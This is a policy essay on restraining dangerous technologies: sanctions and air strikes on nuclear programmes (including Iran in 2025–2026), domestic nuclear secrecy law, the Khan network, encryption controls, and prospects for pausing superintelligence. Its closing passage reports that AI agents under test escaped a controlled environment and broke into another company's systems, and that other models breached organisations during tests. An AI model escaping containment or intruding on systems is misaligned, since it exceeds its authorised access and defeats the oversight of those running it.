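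In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compared rewards and punishments directly. She gathered yearly data from 1945 to 2012 on countries with weapons programmes and on ten policies that other governments used towards them. She then checked whether each country expanded or cut back its enrichment and plutonium plants the following year.

| Policy in force | Plants cut back | Plants expanded |
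|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 12.2% of years | 15.5% |
| No such agreement | 5.1% | 14.1% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 6.3% | 16.3% |
| No nuclear sanctions | 9.1% | 14.4% |

After Petrovics adjusted for the other policies, the period and each country's recent behaviour, a cooperation agreement raised the odds of a cutback by about 80 per cent. Nuclear sanctions had no statistically significant effect on cutbacks or expansion. Her results support the claim that sanctions seldom reverse a programme, but not her stronger suggestion that they make things worse.

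These findings also do not contradict Miller, because Petrovics studied only countries that already had weapons programmes, which the threat of sanctions had failed to deter. Rewards raise a similar selection problem, since governments tend to offer reactors to countries they trust and impose sanctions on those they don't. Some countries that accepted an agreement and cut back might have cut back without it.

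Another weakness of her sample is that at least 32 of the 77 cutbacks in the comparison must have happened in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, since her appendix lists only 45 outside them. When the United States or France closed an old plant, it was usually not giving up anything that nonproliferation policy was meant to eliminate. Both countries also had many nuclear cooperation agreements, which could make such agreements look more effective than they are.

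Petrovics describes Iran's nuclear expansion after 2005 as a response to threats and new sanctions, but Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant in August 2005, more than a year before the Security Council first imposed sanctions. The breakdown of talks with Europe may still have been partly to blame.

In her results, military disputes, which range from threats to actual attacks, had a larger effect on cutbacks than cooperation agreements did. Disputes nearly tripled the odds that a country would cut back its plants in the following year, but they also raised the odds of expansion by about 90 per cent.

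## Military attacks on weapons programmes

Attacks on nuclear plants are much rarer than the military disputes in Petrovics's data. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers hit a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's atomic research. In the 1980s, Iraqi aircraft repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr. A peacetime attack is a bigger decision because it may start a war.

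### Which programmes become targets

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Countries were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when the two countries had already fought each other, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic.

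The coefficient for past fighting is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues reproduced this result in 2020 using the original data and code. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting almost certainly raises the risk of attack, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking. This is harder to accept, because their study counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks. It is therefore better at showing which programmes make other governments consider bombing than why most of those governments decide against it. In the two most important cases, fear of the consequences seems to have mattered a good deal.

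### The Soviet Union and China

General Groves thought the Soviet Union was far behind, but he wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. No president tried this, although the American monopoly lasted until August 1949.

The United States had few bombs in those years, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and only a rough idea of where the Soviet plants were. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and estimated that it might kill 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender. American officials also felt little urgency, since the CIA still thought in July 1949 that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. A 1950 review of American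 strategy rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. That objection may have been sincere, but American leaders never had to weigh it against a military plan that looked likely to work.

American officials considered an attack on China's programme more seriously. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the partial test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in April 1964 advised against an attack, on the grounds that China could rebuild, that the bombers might miss important plants, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change much while the United States could still destroy China. In September, Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.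 They sounded out the Soviets again, through their ambassador, without success.

China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium, but the fallout showed that China had used enriched uranium, from a plant the analysts had thought was not ready. An attack on the plants that worried them most might therefore have failed to stop the test.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

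In 1981, Israel faced a much weaker opponent in Iraq, which was already at war with Iran. Iraq's main nuclear project was a single French-built reactor, Osirak, which had not yet started operating. Eight Israeli aircraft bombed it on 7 June, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from Iraqi documents and interviews with Iraqi scientists that the programme was drifting before the attack, and that Saddam had not clearly committed to building a bomb. Afterwards he ordered a secret effort to enrich uranium, with far more money and staff. According to the Belfer Center, the attack set off a much more determined effort, which had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. This effort produced the calutrons that inspectors found that year.

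Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq never got a bomb. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, as saying that Iraq's programme never fully resumed, which is hard to reconcile with what inspectors found in 1991. A better defence is that Iraq had to start again with a slower method and had still not finished ten years later. But Osirak was a poor route to a bomb, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been in the building, so the raid may have delayed a danger that was already years away. Braut-Hegghammer has strong evidence of how the programme changed but weaker evidence of why, since the war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb.

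In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria denied that it was a reactor, razed what was left and gave inspectors few answers, and they learned more only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The IAEA's director general said in September 2026 that the building had been a nearly complete reactor able to make material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). At another site, which Syria had first disclosed that July, inspectors found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* reports that 55 tonnes of it was already in fuel rods, about one full load for the North Korean reactor that al-Kibar copied. The IAEA's Board closed the Syrian file by consensus in September, according to the news site Lebanon24.

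No evidence has appeared that Assad tried to build another reactor. Syria had depended on North Korea for the first one, and from 2011 it was in a civil war. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Assad not to retaliate. Al-Kibar is the strongest example in favour of bombing a weapons programme, but the fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years.

Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, studied the effects of attacks in wartime and peacetime and found both clear successes and clear failures. The Belfer Center suggests one reason for the difference. A country that has lost a research reactor bought from abroad may be unable to replace it, while one that can make its own centrifuges and fuel, as Iran could by 2025, may recover much faster.

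### What the June 2025 strikes destroyed

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had contained nuclear material. Three were the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and four were plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. The attacks also damaged an unfinished reactor at Khondab.

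The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the strikes had disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). That was every centrifuge installed at the three plants. The strikes also destroyed equipment for making uranium metal, which Iran would need for a bomb (Rauf, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, 2025).

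The IAEA and Western powers believe that most of Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The IAEA thinks much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images in early 2026 showed vehicles regularly moving around the tunnel entrance.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

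Suppose Iran has a hidden plant with 200 centrifuges, each doing five units of separative work a year, for a total of 1,000. Starting from natural uranium, the plant would need more than five years to enrich enough for one bomb. Starting from uranium at 60 per cent, it would need only about 110 more units of work, which would take about 40 days. The strikes could therefore destroy more than 99 per cent of Iran's centrifuges and Iran could still produce weapons-grade uranium fairly quickly, provided it can get the 60 per cent material out and has somewhere to enrich it.

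### Were nuclear sites hit again in 2026?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. The first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Reports conflict on whether this war, like the first, included attacks on nuclear facilities.

The IAEA's report of 4 June 2026 answers most of the question. It describes attacks on "the sites of some nuclear facilities", and gives details of three places:

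| Site | What the IAEA saw in satellite images |
|---|---|
| Natanz | Damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant, and later to buildings with no nuclear role |
| Bushehr | Damage to a structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor |
| Khondab | Severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use |

Attackers hit nuclear sites again, but the IAEA did not report that they destroyed another enrichment plant or a reactor. Some of the confusion arises because the IAEA does not class the heavy-water plant, which had the worst damage of the three, as a nuclear facility.

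Events after that report are less clear. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June, but it did not hold, and by 22 July American forces had struck Iran 12 nights in a row. The targets they named were military, such as missile stores and air defences (Singh, 2026, *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran*). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that attackers had also bombed safeguarded nuclear facilities in this period. The Iranian news site Tabnak's account of the IAEA's September report mentions only the March damage at Khondab, so Najafi's claim remains unconfirmed.

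The war had not ended by early December. CBS News' *Live Updates* describes a closed Strait of Hormuz, an American blockade of Iranian ports and talk of new Israeli strikes.

### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety. Iran later let them back into undamaged sites, and in September it agreed in Cairo on a procedure for inspecting the bombed ones. It cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Since February 2026 inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, once in June and once in September.

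Iran gives legal and practical reasons for blocking inspections. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argues that no country can open its plants to inspectors during a war, and that the agency accepted this when it withdrew its staff. He cites two rules of treaty law that excuse a state from its obligations when meeting them becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. Other officials have added conditions. In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, asked for an agreed protocol on wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November a deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

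Britain, France, Germany and the United States answered Najafi in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026). They conceded that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. They also said that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Iran's argument about inspectors' safety is reasonable for a visit to a tunnel that aircraft might soon bomb, but much weaker for paperwork. The IAEA had offered to examine the design of the fourth enrichment plant in an office in Tehran, and Iran did not arrange that either. Najafi also said that Iran had never suspended its obligations, although in July 2025 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors' safety is probably not Iran's main worry, but transparency does pose an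 unusually serious security risk for Iran, because the United States and Israel have attacked it twice, the second time during negotiations.

### Four ways to measure success

People who disagree about whether an attack worked are often measuring different results. Destroyed equipment is the easiest to see from the air. How long the attack delays the programme depends on how quickly the country can replace what it lost. An attack may also change how much the government wants a bomb and how much outsiders know about what it is doing.

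| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Iran, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment destroyed | One reactor, not yet running | One reactor, nearly complete | Three enrichment plants and most of the fuel industry |
| Time gained | Disputed, but no bomb ten years later | At least 17 years | Unknown while the uranium is missing |
| Intent | Stronger, on the Iraqi evidence | No known second attempt | Unknown |
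| Knowledge | Worse, because work moved to secret buildings | Poor, with the fuel hidden until 2026 | Almost none outside Bushehr |

President Trump has repeatedly said that the strikes obliterated Iran's nuclear capabilities, which is roughly true of the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. His government has nevertheless offered a reward for information about the programme, as Scripps News reported in *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026). An attack can destroy known facilities and still leave the attacker with very poor knowledge of what remains.

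### The case for the strikes

By June 2025 Iran was closer to weapons-grade uranium than any other NPT member without nuclear weapons had openly come. Sanctions had not stopped it, and the limits it accepted in 2015 had broken down. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb might have taken days or weeks, so other governments could not count on having time to respond if Iran decided to build one. Eighteen months later it had no working enrichment plant that outsiders knew of. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

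A delay can also have benefits beyond the years gained, because political conditions may change in the meantime. If Syria had finished its reactor at al-Kibar, it might have had plutonium when its civil war began. The Islamic State group later held the area around the site, and Assad eventually lost power. Israel did not foresee any of this when it attacked the reactor in 2007.

The other argument is that attacking Iran deters other governments from pursuing similar programmes. If Iran had reached the nuclear threshold without being attacked, they could have learned that the great powers would complain and then accept it. After two wars, they have to expect that a nuclear programme may lead to air strikes as well as sanctions, and that they may lose decades of investment in twelve days. Countries considering their own enrichment plants would have the most reason to take note. They can also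 see that a friendly country's veto in the Security Council offers less protection than it used to.

### The case against

American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorised one. He had also said for years that Islam forbids such weapons, though he may not have meant it. He is now dead, and his successors have seen their country bombed while it had no nuclear weapon. If they respond as Saddam did, the strikes will have turned a government that was keeping its options open into one that wants a weapon. Other governments may conclude that they should build their nuclear sites deeper underground and finish a weapon sooner. Eslami says that Iran put nuclear sites underground because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning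 strikes* (2026).

The strikes also ended most of the monitoring that would reveal such a decision. Inspectors regularly measured the uranium enriched to 60 per cent until June 2025, but now nobody outside Iran can say where all of it is. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) adds that negotiators have to rely on their own countries' intelligence, so they have no agreed facts to start from.

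The war has also killed at least 8,000 people since February 2026, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The IAEA's director general said that a drone strike in May forced a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates to use backup diesel generators (IAEA, 2026). Not all of this harm can fairly be blamed on the nuclear dispute, since Iran, Israel and the United States had other reasons to fight. But the attackers said in 2026, as in 2025, that they wanted to keep Iran from getting a bomb, which suggests they did not think the first strikes had achieved this.

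### How long the delay has to last

Much of the disagreement comes from how far ahead each side is looking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government has a 30 per cent chance of deciding to build a bomb and would need two years to do it. An attack makes the government angrier and more afraid, which raises the chance to 60 per cent, but it also raises the time needed to six years. The attack therefore lowers the chance that the government has a bomb five years later from 30 per cent to zero, but raises the chance that it has one after ten years from 30 per cent to 60.

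The attack is still the better choice if something else is likely to remove the danger within six years, though in Syria this took a little over 17, or if the attacker is willing to strike again whenever the programme recovers. Israel and the United States seem to be relying on repeated strikes, and in December 2026 Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense". But they would first have to find what Iran has rebuilt. In June 2025 they had years of IAEA reports to help them choose targets, whereas each further attack will have to depend more on spies, satellites and informers.

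## Enforcement against people and companies inside a country

A government that learns of a secret uranium workshop on its own territory can get a warrant and send the police. No other state can veto the search, and the owner has no army. If the workshop is abroad, the government may have to choose between ineffective sanctions and an air raid that starts a war. Domestic law also eases the assurance problem. Where courts are independent, a company that follows published rules can expect the authorities to leave it alone, and can sue if they don't.

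Restrictions on private groups also have wider support than restrictions on countries. Governments that disagree about whether India or Iran may have nuclear weapons all want to keep them from private groups, which might use them against any government. Hardly anyone campaigns for a private right to own them.

Policing can still fail. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted nuclear weapons, bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there. It never came close to building a bomb, but it made the nerve agent sarin, which its members released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The Japanese police had been slow to act, partly because they were wary of investigating a registered religion. The sect's nuclear plans probably failed because bomb material was hard to get, not because the police stopped them.

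### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put almost the whole US nuclear industry under government control. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, became the only lawful owner of plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission also took ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and compensated the previous owners. It could lend some to researchers, but never enough for a weapon. Anyone who sold or shipped more than trivial amounts of mined uranium needed a licence.

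The Act made secrecy the default by defining "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission cleared for publication. An idea could be secret as soon as someone had it, even someone who had never seen a government file, whereas most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document. Inventors had to report any discovery useful for making bombs or their material within 60 days.

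A person who knowingly possessed bomb material without permission faced up to five years in prison. Disclosing restricted data with reason to believe it would harm the United States carried up to ten years. If the offender intended that harm, a jury could recommend the death penalty. The commission could also ask a court to stop someone who was about to break the law.

The Act also barred the United States from sharing industrial nuclear information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This cut off Britain, which had helped build the wartime bomb. In January 1947, Britain decided to make its own. It would probably have wanted one anyway, but the law gave it another reason.

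Congress relaxed government ownership with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let companies own and run reactors under licence but kept the rules on restricted data.

### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The writer, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with no security clearance. Officials replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

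In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical passages. The editors argued that the information was already public. The government answered that public facts can become dangerous when someone puts them together, and that some of the article's main ideas had never been published. Warren accepted the second claim, which the physicist Hans Bethe supported in a sworn statement.

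Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He also reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

This argument depends on the order being likely to keep the information from spreading, and that turned out to be unlikely. A researcher for the magazine's side found a weapons report with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. In June, the defendants unsuccessfully asked the District Court to lift the order. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information.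 According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government then gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November.

The government could stop one publisher from printing the article for about six months, but it could not stop everyone else who could work out the same ideas. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country get a hydrogen bomb. One reason may be that a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so a reader would still have to get plutonium or enriched uranium.

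### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s and ran the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They divided the work among several countries, with a factory in Malaysia making centrifuge parts and a businessman in Dubai arranging shipments. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying Malaysian-made parts to Libya.

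Domestic enforcement depends on each country's laws and its government's willingness to use them, and Khan's network exploited this. Malaysia had no general law controlling exports of such parts, and its police cleared the factory. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan. He confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest but never stood trial, so no court examined how much his government had known.

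President George W. Bush had asked the UN Security Council in September 2003 for a resolution against private proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mainly because he feared that terrorists would get them. The exposure of Khan's network strengthened his case. In April 2004 the Council, of which Pakistan was then a member, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to outlaw the making, acquiring, transfer or use of these weapons by anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority. States must also guard and account for sensitive materials and control their borders and exports. These obligations also bind India, Pakistan and Israel, which have not joined the NPT.

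The Council set up a committee to monitor the resolution. The table combines figures from a statement by the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) with later ones from UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026).

| Step | States |
|---|---|
| Have reported to the committee at least once | 185 of 193 |
| Have named an official as contact point | 157 |
| Have submitted a voluntary action plan | 39 |
| Have export-control laws, among members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN | 6 of 11 |

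The first row overstates what states have done, because a government can send a report without passing a law, or pass a law without training anyone to enforce it. The last row is more worrying, since Khan's network had its parts made in Southeast Asia. The resolution contains no penalties for states that do nothing. The committee approved its first technical guide on export controls in 2025, more than two decades after the resolution. In March 2026 it was waiting for a chair, and its expert group had vacancies.

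Companies do some of the work. The delivery firm DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it checks shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European sanctions lists. This should catch buyers whose names are already on a list, but a new front company would probably get through.

### If anyone could make a bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery could produce a nuclear explosion. Most of the enforcement that works today would then fail, because it relies on controlling access to bomb material.

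| Method | Real nuclear weapons | Bostrom's bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling material | Few people can get plutonium or enriched uranium | Every home contains the ingredients |
| Finding the work | Plants are large and take years to build | Anyone could work in a kitchen |
| Controlling exports | Suppliers can refuse to sell special equipment | Nobody needs special equipment |
| Keeping the design secret | Secrecy slows a programme | One leak is enough |
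| Threatening punishment | Most governments want to survive | Some attackers expect to die |

If one person in a million would use such a bomb, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 attackers. If police stopped 99.9 per cent of them in time, eight would still succeed. Police mostly investigate crimes after they happen and tolerate some failures, which is acceptable for crimes like burglary but not for attacks that could destroy cities.

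Bostrom writes that prevention might require everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they came in, and officers would look at anything suspicious and send help or police. An attacker could prepare in any place without the system, so every country would need it. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need much stronger global governance.

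The objection from liberty is that nobody would have a private conversation again, including the great majority who would never hurt anyone. False alarms would also be constant. Even if the software wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, officers would have about 2.2 million to check every day.

Abuse of power may be the greater danger. Officers who can see someone assembling a bomb could also use the system to watch people organising a strike or an opposition party. A government with these powers could prevent any attempt to remove it, and if it ruled the whole world, no foreign country could shelter its opponents. Bostrom acknowledges the risk of tyranny and does not recommend building the system now, but he argues that it could be justified if the alternative were the end of civilisation. Most people might agree, but nobody knows whether scientists will ever discover a weapon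 that could end civilisation, and governments would have to build much of the system before finding out.

His example is also extreme. If ordinary uranium worked in a bomb without enrichment, governments would have to seize the mines and give up nuclear power. Any country with uranium deposits could probably arm itself, but police wouldn't need to monitor people's kitchens. A ban requires more surveillance when more people could break it with things they already have.

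### The attempt to restrict encryption

Strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, is closer to Bostrom's case because anyone with a computer can copy and use it. In the early 1990s the US government classed it as a munition. Companies could sell strong products at home, but they generally had to weaken exported versions to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to find one in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 128-bit key, the kind in American versions of some web browsers, has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many.

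Encryption software got past the controls almost from the start. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

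In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Few people wanted to buy it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to defeat the part that gave the government access. The administration lifted most of the export limits on encryption in 2000.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares encryption with nuclear technology and two other fields. It concludes that knowledge and software are far harder to govern than physical things, which are the main focus of most effective controls. Encryption software was easy to copy, but the controls on it also met opposition. Software companies were losing foreign sales, banks and online shops needed secure connections, and civil-liberties groups argued that code is a form of speech. The government had neither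 a chokepoint nor a consensus behind the controls, so we can't tell from this case whether one of them would have been enough.

### The halt in American nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger thinks people underestimate what ordinary regulation can do. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he responds to writers such as Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who fear that a long ban on AI progress would need a world government or a global police state. His example is the lack of new nuclear power plants in the United States from 1978 until 2023. On his account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new plants cost too much, and the rest of society carried on. Someone told in 1978 that no new plants would be built for so long might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship.

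In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Heninger concedes that his dates are not quite fair, because they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another that builders began in 2013. Utilities also opened dozens of reactors in the 1980s that they had begun earlier, but they started no new ones for about 35 years.

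Regulation was probably only one cause of the decline in new nuclear plants. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow, expensive projects harder to finance. Utilities were cancelling orders even before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 turned more of the public against nuclear power. If new plants were becoming a bad investment anyway, regulators faced much less resistance than a government would if it tried to stop something profitable.

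The halt was also limited to the United States. France built most of its reactors after 1974, and Russian and Chinese companies now lead the export market. Heninger replies that countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970, so American rules may have slowed invention everywhere. He argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because most innovation in an industry happens in a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere. This is plausible, but reactor designs might have changed slowly even without American rules, since a new type is expensive to test and the old ones work.

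A stronger objection is that the United States could easily do without new nuclear plants. Coal and gas produced the same electricity, and no rival gained a military advantage by building more power stations. Even as it made civilian reactors uneconomical, the United States kept paying for military ones. In the same decades, its navy launched dozens of nuclear-powered submarines, because no other engine could keep a submarine under water for months. The navy ran its own reactor programme outside the commission's licensing system.

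Heninger's other examples only partly answer this. He cites human cloning and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, but few governments see either as vital to their security. He also cites biological weapons, though he admits that the Soviet Union broke the ban on them.

Nuclear power is evidence against the claim that stopping a technology always takes a police state. A nuclear power plant costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and cannot move, so regulators could stop one by withholding a licence, without watching private citizens. Withholding licences would not have stopped PGP, an encryption program that anyone with a computer could copy and share.

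Heninger also accepts that most of his evidence covers pauses of about 50 years. Barnett thinks existing institutions might manage to pause AI research for that long, but not for a thousand years. Heninger replies that a police state would not last a thousand years either unless each generation came to believe in it. His reply is a good reason to doubt that force alone makes a ban permanent, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary regulation to last that long.

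## Whether the conditions hold for advanced AI

Barnett and Heninger disagree about how long governments could restrain AI research, but neither the United States nor China has tried to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Whether they could do so depends on much the same things as with nuclear weapons: how dangerous they think superintelligence is, what each would gain by building it, and whether they agree about the danger and the gains.

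### What researchers think

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so every estimate of the danger is a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question, from 2023, was about the likelihood of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

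These figures are better evidence of what researchers believe than of the true risk, since nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. They also depend on who answers. Before hearing the speakers, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people that range from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy), including 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton. The survey is also three years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

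A 5 per cent chance of extinction would be an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry, but even a risk that large might not produce restraint. In Milinski and colleagues' climate game, no group reached its target when the chance of loss was 10 per cent.

### What the American public thinks

Polls from autumn 2026 show that most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing it would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When asked to choose, 73 per cent said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", including about three-quarters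 of Democrats and about half of Republicans, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Many people who want AI to slow down do not want a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an October poll reported by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of many lost jobs, and 33 per cent of human extinction. A government could respond to the more common fears with rules on computer security and employment, without restricting the development of superintelligence. None of these polls covered China, whose government would also have to support a ban.

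### The statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, among the signatories. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

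The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a ban with a condition for lifting it. That condition would be hard to meet, because a modest number of respected dissenters could prevent a broad consensus for decades.

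The institute also published its own poll of Americans, in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That seems to overstate what the second figure shows, since someone can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

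### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic, a rival AI company, disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

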